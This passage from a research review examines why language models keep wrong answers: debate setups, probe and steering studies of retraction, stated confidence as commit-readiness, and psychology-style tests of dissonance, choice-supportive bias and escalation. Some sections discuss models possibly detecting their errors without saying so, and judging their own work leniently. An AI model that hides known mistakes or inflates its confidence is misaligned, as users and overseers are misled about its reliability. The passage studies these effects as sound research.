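In Qian's experiment, mixing models from different developers affected the debaters' written replies more than their choices. Under hostile instructions, mixed pairs reported partial disagreement in 44% of replies, compared with 12% for copies of one model. The debaters changed their choice in only 4 to 5% of turns, whether or not the group was mixed.

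Debates between different models are also harder to judge fairly. When GPT-4 judged debates between itself and GPT-3.5, it preferred GPT-4's answer whichever side GPT-4 was on. Liang and colleagues suspect that it favoured its own model, but GPT-4 was also the stronger debater and probably gave better answers. They recommend using either the same model for every role or a judge that differs from all the debaters.

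### Private first answers and early stopping

If agents answer before they see each other's work, their answers are separate pieces of evidence, and a vote can use them before any agent conforms to the others. Most of the debates described here start this way, so they do not show how much answering privately helps, but they do illustrate how a system can use the first answers to decide whether to hold a debate.

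Chen and colleagues' collaborative design skips the debate when the two models already agree. This saves computation and prevents a debate from overturning a right answer they share, but it leaves shared mistakes uncorrected. Adding the same rule to competitive debate improved its scores, but it still scored lower than the collaborative version for every pair of models.

Stopping a debate early can help even when the agents disagree. Liang and colleagues got better translations when the judge could end the debate than when it ran for a fixed number of rounds. Becker and colleagues instead tried to repair debates that were getting worse. One agent checked for a decline after each turn, and if it found one, another agent gave the debaters feedback. This reduced the number of declining debates by 31% and raised accuracy by up to 3.6% with weaker models.

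### When changed prompts help

Oh and colleagues designed their remedy to address the two causes of entrenchment. The model first restates the problem and writes general strategies for winning, which is meant to correct its initial bias. Each agent then writes its own version of the prompt, so the agents approach the problem differently.

The first step raised GPT-4o mini's share of correct moves from 40% to 57%, averaged over four games, before any debate. GPT-4o improved from 41% to 47%, but simply asking it to reason step by step had the same effect. Qwen3 4B did not improve. The method helped less in Chomp, which has no known general strategy, so it seems to work by getting a model to apply a strategy it already knows.

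Giving agents different prompts also helped. In four variants of Nim and Fibonacci Nim, these agents won more games than agents that all received the same improved prompt. The comparison is useful because both groups debated and had the strategic advice.

The benefit was smaller outside games. On common-sense questions, GPT-4o scored 83.9% both with the full method and without any debate. On difficult competition mathematics, o3-mini, a reasoning model, improved from 72.0% to 82.7%, but the paper reports that a vote among independently sampled answers performed about as well in some settings.

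Collaborative prompts have a similar limit. They ask debaters to support claims with quotations, which the software checks against the source, and to point out possible weaknesses in their own arguments. On error detection, debates with these prompts beat voting even when the vote used more model calls. On school mathematics, however, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B together scored 90.6%, slightly below the 90.8% from a vote among samples from Qwen alone.

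Asking agents to disagree more is less promising. Liang and colleagues found that total opposition between agents did not produce the best translations, and Qian found that forcing agents to disagree rarely changed an answer. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools instead, because agents that start from the same prompt and similar knowledge can rarely supply a fact that the others lack. This has not yet been tested in Qian's setup.

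## Measurements inside the network

A model's replies show whether it kept an answer, but several causes can produce the same reply. With open models, researchers can also examine the numbers the network computes as it writes, and change them to see whether the reply changes. They have used these methods to study why models rarely take back wrong answers unprompted, and what a model's stated confidence indicates.

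### Probes and steering

At each layer, the network represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, such as hidden states recorded after right and wrong answers. If the probe can then sort new examples correctly, the hidden states contain information that separates the two groups, though the network may not use it.

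Steering tests whether changing the hidden state changes what the model does. Researchers take the average hidden state after right answers and subtract the average after wrong ones, which gives a direction *v*. While the model is running, they replace a hidden state *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

A positive α makes the state more like states that follow right answers, and a negative α makes it more like states that follow wrong ones. If the model then behaves differently, the direction affects its behaviour, although this does not show what the direction represents.

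### Wrong answers that the model can recognise

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) used both methods to study retraction. It tested models on two kinds of question that they often get wrong. One kind sets two conditions, as in "Name a politician who was born in New York City." The other gives a celebrity's parent and asks for the child, which is harder for models than naming the parent of a given celebrity.

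Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately, as in Zhang and colleagues' test for snowballing. For example, a model might answer the first question with Hillary Clinton but say separately that she was born in Chicago. Yang and Jia then placed each wrong answer in the model's turn and let the model continue. A second model judged whether the continuation took the answer back.

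The three small models tested rarely retracted their wrong answers. The highest rate was 26%, for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about birthplaces. The retractions were usually justified, since 90% of Llama's retractions on these questions were of wrong answers.

The low retraction rates depend partly on the size of the model and the wording of the question. Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53% of its wrong answers about birthplaces. The 8B model retracted 46% when the question began "Can you name", and only 6% when it ended "Just name one."

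The separate questions are also easier, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, so a model that keeps "Hillary Clinton" may never have retrieved her birthplace while answering. It still failed to correct the error, but that is weak evidence that it had detected the error and not reported it.

### What the belief probe predicted

Yang and Jia considered two explanations for the missing retractions. The model might treat its wrong answer as true while it writes, or it might register the error and not mention it. To decide between them, they trained a probe on 2,400 right and wrong answers from three other sets of questions. None of this training data involved retraction. They call the probe's score the model's momentary belief, to distinguish it from the stored knowledge that the separate questions reveal.

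The probe was poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers they would retract. The models tended to retract answers with low scores. Yang and Jia conclude, in line with the first explanation, that a model keeps a wrong answer because it believes the answer at that moment, even though its stored knowledge contradicts it.

This belief is different from ordinary uncertainty, which predicted Llama 3.1 8B's retractions little or no better than guessing. Studies of probes usually report AUROC, which for retraction is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen retracted answer above a randomly chosen kept one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's uncertainty about each word of its answer gave 0.52, and the variation among its answers when it tried the question several times gave 0.53 or less.

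### Steering towards belief and disbelief

Yang and Jia then steered the models only at the last token of the answer. The table shows the share of wrong answers each model retracted.

| Model | Questions | No steering | Towards disbelief | Towards belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Birthplaces | 25.8% | 92.7% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Celebrities' parents | 14.8% | 76.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Birthplaces | 11.2% | 83.6% | 1.3% |
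| Qwen2.5 7B | Celebrities' parents | 2.9% | 70.0% | 0.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Birthplaces | 13.2% | 76.2% | 0.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Celebrities' parents | 1.5% | 74.2% | 0% |

The text of the question and answer was the same in all three conditions. Whether a model defends a wrong answer therefore depends on how the network has represented that answer, as well as on the text itself.

Steering did not make the models better at spotting mistakes. The published rates imply that Llama 3.1 8B, when steered towards disbelief, retracted 93% of its wrong answers about birthplaces and 87% of its right ones. Without steering, it retracted only 3% of the right ones.

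Yang and Jia also tried steering on 188 school mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong. In one, a computer restarts 40% of the way through a download and has to start the download again from zero. The model wrote that 60% of the file remained. When Yang and Jia steered it towards disbelief around that figure, it went on to write that the whole file had to be downloaded again. Steering towards disbelief led to the right answer on 38% of the 188 problems. Steering towards belief also did so on 18%, so part of the gain probably came from disturbing the calculation, regardless of direction.

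### Two routes from belief to retraction

The signal affects retraction partly by changing whether the model goes on to check its answer. Llama 3.1 8B ended its sentence or reply immediately after the answer in 74% of the birthplace examples. When steered towards disbelief, it almost never did so and tended to add details such as the person's birthplace, which could reveal the conflict with the question.

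Yang and Jia tested how much retraction depends on whether the model stops after its answer by adding the word "is", which made it continue. This alone raised Llama's retraction rate on birthplaces from 26% to 57%, much as adding "Wait" helped models in Tsui's experiments. With "is" added, steering towards belief left the rate at 32% instead of near zero, so much of the near-zero result had evidently come from making Llama stop early.

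Stopping cannot explain every missing retraction. Qwen2.5 7B hardly ever stopped after a birthplace answer, but it retracted only 11% of the wrong ones. Adding "is" made no real difference to Llama on the questions about celebrities' parents.

The second route is through attention, the mechanism by which each new token draws on earlier ones. An attention weight determines how much the new token takes from an earlier token, and a value vector contains the information it takes. Yang and Jia copied the weights and the value vectors separately from a steered run into an unsteered one. With "is" in place, copying the weights raised Llama's retraction rate on birthplaces only from 57% to 59%, while copying the value vectors raised it to 98%, about the same as full steering. The later tokens therefore drew on the answer about as much as before, but received different information about it.

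This result is less surprising than it may seem, because the network computes value vectors from the hidden state, which the steering had altered. The experiment also copied value vectors at every layer, but copied weights from only 48 attention heads (the units that each compute their own weights).

### What fine-tuning changed

Yang and Jia next trained the models on examples that followed a right answer with "is the correct answer" and a wrong one with "is not the correct answer". On new birthplace questions, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 85% of its wrong answers, up from 26%. The published rates imply that it also rejected 24% of its right answers, up from 3%.

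The old steering directions still worked on the trained model. Steering towards disbelief made it reject every wrong answer, and steering towards belief made it reject 28% of them. The old probe's scores also matched the facts more closely than before. Yang and Jia take this to mean that the training made the model's momentary beliefs more accurate and left the link between belief and retraction in place. But the trained model gives a verdict on every answer, so part of the improvement may come from making it consider whether each answer is right.

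Steering Llama without retraining it produced a similar result. A separate probe classified each answer as right or wrong, and the software steered the model towards belief or disbelief accordingly. Llama then retracted 74% of its wrong answers, and 81% of its retractions were justified.

None of these measurements cover reasoning models, which Yang and Jia excluded because they retract often and explore unnecessary alternatives. These models often write remarks such as "Wait, no, that's not right" in their reasoning. The same internal signal might produce those remarks, or training might have taught the models to check regardless of that signal.

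### Belief or readiness to retract

The probe might measure whether the model believes its answer is true, or only whether it is about to retract it. The probe was trained on right and wrong answers, with no retractions, which favours the first reading. A comparison by Yang and Jia also favours it. They built a steering direction from retracted and kept answers, and it produced fewer retractions than the belief direction did. Over half of its retractions about birthplaces took an awkward form, such as the person's name followed by "'s friend".

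*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) points out, however, that a model may separate true statements from false ones by some property other than truth. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong answers in Yang and Jia's training material, so the probe may have learned to detect answers that fit their question badly. The models' own wrong answers presumably fit better, which would explain why the probe missed so many of them.

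Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that context which should not affect a statement's truth often changes the output of truth probes. But they also found that moving a premise's representation along one of the directions these probes identify affected how the network represented the conclusion, so these directions seem to play a part in how models draw inferences.

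A probe can also succeed by recognising the names in a question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) compared how well models and probes predicted the outcome of a conflict between two beliefs. Probes given only the network's initial representations of the names, before any context, did at least as well as the models. The paper suggests that these probes relied on simple properties such as how common a name is. Yang and Jia's belief probe began to predict retraction only in the middle layers, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation for their results.

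The same concern applies to the separate probe Yang and Jia used to decide which way to steer. For Llama, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones 82% of the time. If it did so by detecting a trace of the error, the network contained information that the belief probe missed, and a model might still know that its answer is wrong without saying so. But Yang and Jia supplied some of the right answers themselves, because the models produced too few, so the probe may have learned to distinguish those names from the ones the models tended to choose.

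Tsui offers a different explanation for the missing corrections, based on whose text the model seems to be reading. The steering direction separates hidden states for errors in the model's own reply from those for errors in the user's message. Moving the hidden state towards those for user errors made models correct more of their own errors. Stronger steering had a larger effect, while a random direction generally had little. How readily a model corrects itself may therefore change even when whether it takes the statement to be true does not.

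### A judgement made before anyone asks

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer about 7,200 trivia questions, then showed it each answer again and asked whether it was correct. The model labeled 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones as correct.

A probe on Gemma's hidden state at the line break just after the answer predicted which errors the model would approve when asked to check the answer. Its AUROC was 0.89 or 0.96, depending on the analysis, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of outward signs, such as the model's stated confidence. The hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the request to check, because the request comes later in the text. Whether the model approves an error therefore seems to be mostly determined before the request, at least when the model has to reply without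 reasoning.

After rejecting a wrong answer, Gemma changed it at the next step 97% of the time, compared with 27% after approving one. In both cases, only about 30 to 40% of the new answers were right. The probe also partly predicted which new answers would be right (AUROC 0.61), while the outward signs did not.

Kumaran and colleagues had earlier found that steering just after an answer raised or lowered the model's stated confidence, while steering just before the answer did not. The judgement behind that confidence seems to form once the answer is complete. It could be that the answer is true, or it could be a decision to stand by it.

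### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran tested which of these a model's stated confidence reflects. A model answered a question and then, in a separate request, rated how likely its answer was to be correct on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a third request, it chose whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. The first two requests did not mention this choice.

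The study compared stated confidence with token probability, the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. It covered four models without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) and four with reasoning (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B). The table gives the AUROCs for the four without reasoning on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA.

| Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: showing the answer | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: showing the answer |
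|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

All four models' stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 across all the models, question sets and prompts. For token probability, the average difference was close to zero. One exception was GPT-4o, whose token probability also predicted the decision better, by almost as much as its stated confidence did.

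Even if a model's stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, it could predict the model's decisions better than it predicts whether the answers are correct. Suppose a model shows every answer it rates above 70% and withholds the rest. Its ratings then predict perfectly which answers it shows, but they predict which answers are correct only as well as its knowledge allows.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing the part of token probability that stated confidence could account for, and that remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). Stated confidence thus contains something that influences the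 decision but has little to do with whether the answer is right.

Kumaran calls this commit-readiness, but it might also include sincere mistakes. If a model wrongly finds an obscure answer plausible, it will rate the answer highly and give it to the user. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate of correctness can still count as confidence.

### The decision inside the network

Measurements just after the answer showed the same pattern. In Gemma 4, a probe at this point, before the model had seen the request to decide, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROC for the decision was 0.68, so most of the signal appeared only after the model had answered. Gemma 3 gave similar results.

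The directions for the decision and for correctness were almost perpendicular, which Kumaran treats as evidence that the network represents the two separately. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular, and a probe that predicts correctness poorly gives an imprecise direction.

Steering provides causal evidence that confidence signals inside the model affect whether it withholds an answer. Kumaran took the direction that separated high from low stated confidence in Gemma 4 and removed the part it shared with token probability. Steering towards low confidence along the remaining direction made the model withhold more answers. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 withheld only 15% of its answers without steering. Steering along a direction specific to token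 probability also affected whether the model withheld answers. In Gemma 3, the stated-confidence and token-probability directions overlapped too much for a useful test.

An experimenter could separate belief from commitment by telling a model, before it answers, that mistakes will have serious consequences. The model's judgement of whether the answer is true should stay the same, while its readiness to commit to it should fall. Kumaran varied the caution in the final request, and GPT-4o withheld 72% of its SimpleQA answers with a warning and 35% without one. But the ratings were collected in an earlier step, so the warning could not have affected them.

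### Reading "I am confident" in a dialogue

If these results carry over to conversation, "I am confident" in reply to an objection mainly indicates that the model will keep its answer, and adds little evidence that the answer is right. For Gemma 4, a right answer received a higher rating than a wrong one only 53% of the time (counting ties as half), close to the 50% expected by chance.

Kumaran did not test whether this applies to a dispute. The models gave ratings on request, nobody disagreed with them, and committing meant showing an answer once, not keeping it after a correction.

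Stated confidence is still useful, especially with reasoning models. In four of the seven comparisons where both measures were available, it predicted a reasoning model's correctness better than token probability did. For Qwen 3 with reasoning, stated confidence scored 0.70 on one set of difficult questions, and token probability scored 0.54. When a reasoning model gives its final answer, the probability of that one token reflects little of the uncertainty in the preceding reasoning, so Kumaran treats token probability as only a partial reference for these models.

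A user who doubts an answer may learn more by checking one fact in a new conversation than by asking the model how sure it is, as long as the model has learned that fact correctly.

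## Experiments adapted from the psychology of commitment

Psychologists have long studied people who commit to a view, a choice or an investment and then have reason to reconsider. Some of their experiments are easy to run on a language model because they consist mostly of written instructions and ratings. The experiments isolate single causes, such as having chosen freely or being responsible for a loss, so researchers can test whether the same causes affect a model.

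### Writing an essay for one side

In 1959, Leon Festinger and J. Merrill Carlsmith had students do dull tasks and then paid them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who received one dollar later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students who received twenty. According to Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their beliefs. On this account, one dollar, unlike twenty, was not enough reason to say something untrue, so the students who received it reduced the conflict by coming to like the tasks more.

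In many later experiments, participants wrote essays in favour of something they opposed. According to *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, the usual prediction is that their views will move towards the essay's position, especially if they believe they chose to write the essay. To create this belief, experimenters often tell participants that they may take either side but that one would be more useful.

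Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran a version of this experiment on GPT-4o. In their first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution as a control. The researchers told it that it could freely choose a side, but that they already had more essays of one kind and needed the other. They then announced an unrelated task and asked GPT-4o for its "true perceptions" of Putin, telling it not to base them on the earlier task. It rated his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic effectiveness and his vision on seven-point scales, each in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating could not affect the next.

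GPT-4o rated Putin higher than the control after a favourable essay and lower after a hostile one. The gap between the two essay groups was 3.8 times the typical spread of ratings within a group, which Lehr and colleagues call large by the standards of human experiments. But this measure exaggerates the difference between models and people, because people disagree about Putin, which widens the spread, while every conversation in the study used the same model. If a model's ratings usually vary by a quarter of a point, a half-point shift is twice the spread.

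### The effect of being told to choose

A favourable essay might raise later ratings simply because a model tends to continue in the tone of the text before it, which Lehr and colleagues call a context window effect. They argued that this effect should not depend on whether the model had a choice, so they ran a second study of 900 conversations to test whether choice mattered. Half of the prompts offered a choice as before, and the other half ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. The table shows its average ratings of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall average.

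| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the control essays, favourable essays raised the ratings by 0.95 when GPT-4o had no choice and by 1.24 when it had a nominal choice. Hostile essays lowered them by 0.81 and 1.09. The effect of choice was statistically significant for both kinds of essay. About three quarters of the shift occurred even without a choice, whereas people usually change their views little when they are ordered to write an essay. Lehr and colleagues accept that the shift without choice may be a context window effect. They attribute the rest to a counterpart of the human drive for consistency, and conclude that GPT-4o has developed "some functional analog to the human sense of self".

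GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had a choice and then found them more persuasive. To check this, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 political essays on their quality and on how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for these ratings hardly changed the effect of choice.

The argument from choice shows that more than the essay's tone carries over, but it leaves open other effects of the conversation, because the prompt that offered the choice is also part of the text the model continues. A freely written essay is better evidence of its author's opinion than one written under orders. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, readers of essays about Fidel Castro relied more on the essay to infer the writer's real opinion when they thought the writer had chosen the side. A model that has learned how authors usually behave could make the same inference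 when it predicts what the author of the Putin essay will say next, without any drive to make its own views consistent.

This reading is close to Daniel Bem's self-perception theory of human attitude change, which Lehr and colleagues discuss. The theory holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, without having to feel discomfort. The reading also resembles the proposal by Kumaran and colleagues that a model treats its earlier answer as a sign of the evidence behind it. To test it, an experimenter could describe a stranger who wrote the essay, either freely or under orders, and ask the model to predict how the stranger would rate Putin. If choice had a similar effect on those predictions, the original result would be poor evidence of a self.

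### The dispute over authorship

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that everything a model does depends on the text in its context window, so calling this dependence a rival hypothesis confuses two levels of explanation. They add that small, arbitrary changes in a prompt can alter a model's output greatly, so a difference between two wordings can be explained without assuming that the model has a self. This matters here because the two prompts differed in more than whether they offered a choice. The one with a choice also included a statement that the researchers were collecting both kinds of essay and an explanation of why they needed one of them.

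Cummins and colleagues then repeated the first study three times, varying whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied it. They used the chat website, then the API, then a single block of text containing the whole exchange, with each part labelled as the user's or the model's. In all three versions, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted towards the essay's position, regardless of who had supplied the essay.

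Writing the essay is therefore not necessary for the shift. This is strong evidence against dissonance as the main cause, since people feel no pressure to agree with an essay just because someone handed it to them. But the shift can still be larger in some versions than in others, so the result does not show that authorship makes no difference. Cummins and colleagues also go too far when they deny that models meaningfully distinguish their own text from the user's, because Khullar and colleagues found that several models judged the same work more leniently when it appeared in the model's own turn. The three new experiments did not vary choice, so they do not test the most distinctive finding of Lehr and colleagues.

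In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) write that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and had explicitly denied any evidence of sentience. They also offer new data that they say invalidate the evidence in Cummins et al.'s letter. Their choice of words may have encouraged the objection, because they changed "cognitive consistency" in the preprint's title to "cognitive dissonance" in the published version.

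GPT-4o had learned a great deal about Putin in training, but its ratings of him still moved towards an essay it had written on request. Whatever the cause, this differs from defending an earlier opinion. It is relevant to over-stubbornness because a wrong answer is also text that later replies can follow. The result is evidence that knowledge from training does not prevent a model from following its earlier text, even when the user asks it to disregard that text.

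### Remembering the chosen option as better

People tend to remember the options they chose as better than they were. Linda Henkel and Mara Mather (2007) had participants choose between options with good and bad features and later recall which features belonged to which option. Participants attributed more of the good features to the options they had chosen and more of the bad to those they had rejected. In one experiment, Henkel and Mather misled participants about which option they had chosen. These participants then remembered the option they believed they had chosen more favourably than the one they had actually chosen.

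*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* adapts this task for 17 models. Each model chose between the options in five pairs, where each option had ten features, such as "very comfortable seats" or an unexplained rattle. Later in the same conversation, the model had to match features to options. The original lists were still in the conversation, so any mistake was a failure to use available text rather than a result of forgetting.

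Most models were biased towards assigning good features to the option they had chosen. The GPT models also tended to assign bad features to it, which, unlike the human error, does not make the choice look better. Within a model family, bias was generally weaker in the larger models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no significant bias. The models resembled people in some respects, but their errors seem to come at least partly from careless reading, which better models avoid.

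The researchers therefore designed a second test that did not depend on memory. One copy of a model chose between two job candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral characteristics. Another copy learned of the decision and interpreted the neutral characteristics. GPT-4o scored the interpretations from −5 for very unfavourable to 5 for very favourable. All 19 models in this test described the rejected candidate's neutral characteristics unfavourably, while most described those of the chosen candidate favourably or neutrally. The bias also appeared in decisions about healthcare, public policy, life choices and personal preferences.

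For comparison, 284 university-educated people made the same kind of choice and interpreted the characteristics themselves. Their average scores were 2.11 for the chosen candidate and −2.17 for the rejected one, a gap of 4.3 points. Many of the models had smaller gaps, and the researchers conclude that some models may be better evaluators than people.

That conclusion depends on the wording of the prompt. The people were explaining their own choices, but the evaluating models read only that a candidate "was chosen". When the researchers changed this to "was chosen by you", which is closer to the human task, the gap grew from 3.9 to 5.8 points. That is larger than the human gap, so the models' advantage over people disappeared, at least in this part of the experiment.

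The wider gap after adding "by you" is also the best evidence that attribution matters. Without those words, a model might describe the chosen candidate favourably because being chosen suggests quality, or because the deciding copy had picked the candidate with the stronger features. Neither reason explains why adding "by you" should widen the gap. The words were also inaccurate, because a separate copy had made the decision. As in Henkel and Mather's experiment with false reminders, the effect depended on which option the evaluator had reason to think it had chosen. The result fits the ownership control by Kumaran and colleagues, where the pull of an earlier answer disappeared when the prompt attributed it to another model.

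### Putting more money into a failing division

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it earlier. In the classic experiment, published in 1976, Barry Staw asked business students to act as executives and invest research money in one of a company's two divisions. He then told them how that division had done over the following years and asked them to split a larger sum between the two divisions. Other students made only the second decision, after someone else had made the first. Students put the most money into the original division when it had done badly and they had chosen it themselves.

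In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave this task to o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. To reinforce the model's responsibility, they told it that its job depended on sound judgement. The first investment was $10 million and the second was $20 million. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment, averaged over 500 trials per cell.

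| Who made the first investment | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model showed the reverse of the human pattern. It withdrew from the failing division, and slightly more so when it had made the first investment itself. As an adviser, it never endorsed escalation when a vice-president proposed putting more money into a failing division. The other percentages from the advisory test are hard to interpret, because the paper describes them both as support for escalation and as support for the vice-president's plan.

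One reason for the reversal may be that the prompt contained new financial results and asked for a fresh decision. Akke and colleagues found that models overreacted to new laboratory results, which also came from outside the model. Staw's experiment is also famous, and Barkett and colleagues kept its divisions and dates (1967 and 1972), so the model may have recognised the case and avoided the well-known mistake.

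*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) separated responsibility from the rest of the scenario more cleanly. It tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 1,000 test cases for each bias across a range of industries. To test escalation of commitment, each case described a past decision and evidence that it should have been different. One version attributed the decision to the model and the other to someone else. The model then rated how strongly it intended to change the decision, from 0% to 100%.

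A score of 0 means that attribution made no difference, and a positive score means that the model was more committed to its own decision. GPT-4o scored 0.12, about the score it would get if it were 70% inclined to reverse someone else's decision and 62% inclined to reverse its own. This is a small effect in the same direction as in humans. The prompt told the model that the decision was its own, but there was no earlier reply in which the model had made it. The test therefore isolates attribution and omits the model's own text, which had the larger effect in many of the experiments on earlier answers.

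Two other tests in the survey examined investors' tendency to hold assets that have lost value and sell those that have gained, and people's general tendency to favour the status quo. On average, the models strongly preferred the opposite in both tests. Together with the results for o4-mini, this suggests that models have no general tendency to stay with a losing choice when a prompt sets out the losses and asks what to do next.

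### Groups and assigned identities

Barkett and colleagues found far more escalation when two copies of o4-mini discussed the investment than when one model decided alone. Every discussion followed a bad result and lasted three rounds of messages. When one copy had the final say and the other only advised, 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) ended in escalation. When the two were equals, 249 of 251 (99.2%) did. In the 500 trials where a single model was responsible for a failing investment, it never gave that division more than $8 million of the $20 million.

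The difference is striking, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that one of the divisions received an average of 46.2% of the money in the first condition, 99.2% in the second, and 48.7% overall. The two conditions were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 73%. The first two averages are also identical to the escalation rates, which suggests that the table repeats those rates in the wrong column.

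Entrenchment in debate does not readily explain the result either. Debates tend to strengthen the answer that models already prefer, and o4-mini on its own preferred to withdraw from the failing division. If discussion had strengthened that preference, groups would have escalated less than single models. Something in the group prompts may have changed the models' preference before the discussion began. Recording each copy's preferred allocation before it reads any messages would help check this.

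In another experiment, Barkett and colleagues told o4-mini that it was a vice-president who had championed one division for more than twenty years. The division was declining, and the executive had stock options that depended on it, was going through a divorce and was paying for a child's college. The model gave this division 69% of a $50 million budget on average, and gave it at least 60% in more than 97% of the 2,000 trials.

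The experiment had no version without these pressures, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split, but o4-mini gave a failing division only about a quarter of the money in the simpler task. The gap between the two results is large, though the tasks also differ in many details. Supporting the division could also serve the character's interests, because of the stock options. The model had never made the original decision. It was playing a person with strong reasons to escalate, much as the debaters in competitive debates defended verdicts the researchers had assigned. A model can evidently portray escalation convincingly, which is a risk for anyone who gives an AI system a detailed professional identity, but this is weak evidence that the model is attached to its own choices.

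### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Belief perseverance is the human effect closest to over-stubbornness. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones. They told some participants they had done very well and others they had done badly, then later admitted that they had invented the feedback. Participants given good feedback still rated their ability higher than those given bad feedback.

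The design is valuable because it establishes the error without an answer key. Invented feedback contains no information about ability, so once people know it was invented, the two groups should give the same ratings. Any remaining difference means that people still hold a belief based on the feedback after learning it was invented.

The experiments on models discussed here do not meet this standard. In the survey's test for conservatism (changing a belief too little after new evidence), Malberg and colleagues gave three reasons to prefer one option, stated that it was clearly better, and then gave three reasons to prefer the other. GPT-4o tended to favour whichever option came first, with a score of 0.33. But the first three reasons were never discredited, so the model only had conflicting evidence. The claim that the first option was clearly better could also have influenced the model's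 choice.

Lehr and colleagues came somewhat closer when they told GPT-4o not to base its ratings on the essay task. The ratings still shifted. But an instruction to set an essay aside does not imply that its arguments are false, and GPT-4o might reasonably have found some of them convincing. Text can still do harm after it is withdrawn, as the rejected proposals did in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, but those proposals were instructions and gave the models no reason to believe anything.

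A sound version for models would use an invented subject, so that the model could not have learned the answer in training. The experimenter would give a model false evidence, ask for its conclusion, say that the evidence was fabricated, and ask again. A model that had never seen the evidence would be the baseline. Running the test with and without the model's first conclusion in the conversation would show whether any remaining belief came from the evidence or from the model's commitment to its conclusion. It would also help to vary whether the model explains its conclusion before the retraction, since one account of human perseverance is that people invent explanations for the false result and still believe them after the result is retracted.

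### Similar behaviour, different causes

There is independent evidence that discomfort plays a part in human dissonance. According to *On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State*, studies have found that people's skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, rises while they write essays against their own views. Other experiments have changed how people interpret this arousal. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave participants a pill with no active ingredient before they wrote such an essay. Those who expected the pill to make them tense changed their opinions less, presumably because they blamed the pill for their discomfort.

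None of the experiments on models has an equivalent of the pill. They vary the prompt and measure the reply. This can show that an instruction about choice or ownership affects a model, but not that the model is protecting a self-image or avoiding regret. Lehr and colleagues think the most likely explanation is an emergent mimicry of human characteristics. They also write of "kernels" of a human-like drive for consistency, but their results do not support this stronger claim. To test for a motive, an experimenter would have to find an internal signal that increases when a model's statements conflict, then change that signal and see whether the model still adjusts its ratings.

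Similar behaviour can have different causes. Lehr and colleagues note that researchers have observed consistency effects in animals without language, including monkeys, while a language model presumably acquires them from human writing. The details of the behaviour also differ. In the study of choice-supportive evaluation, one human participant praised a chosen candidate because results matter more than process. The researchers saw no model defend its bias by appealing to personal values.

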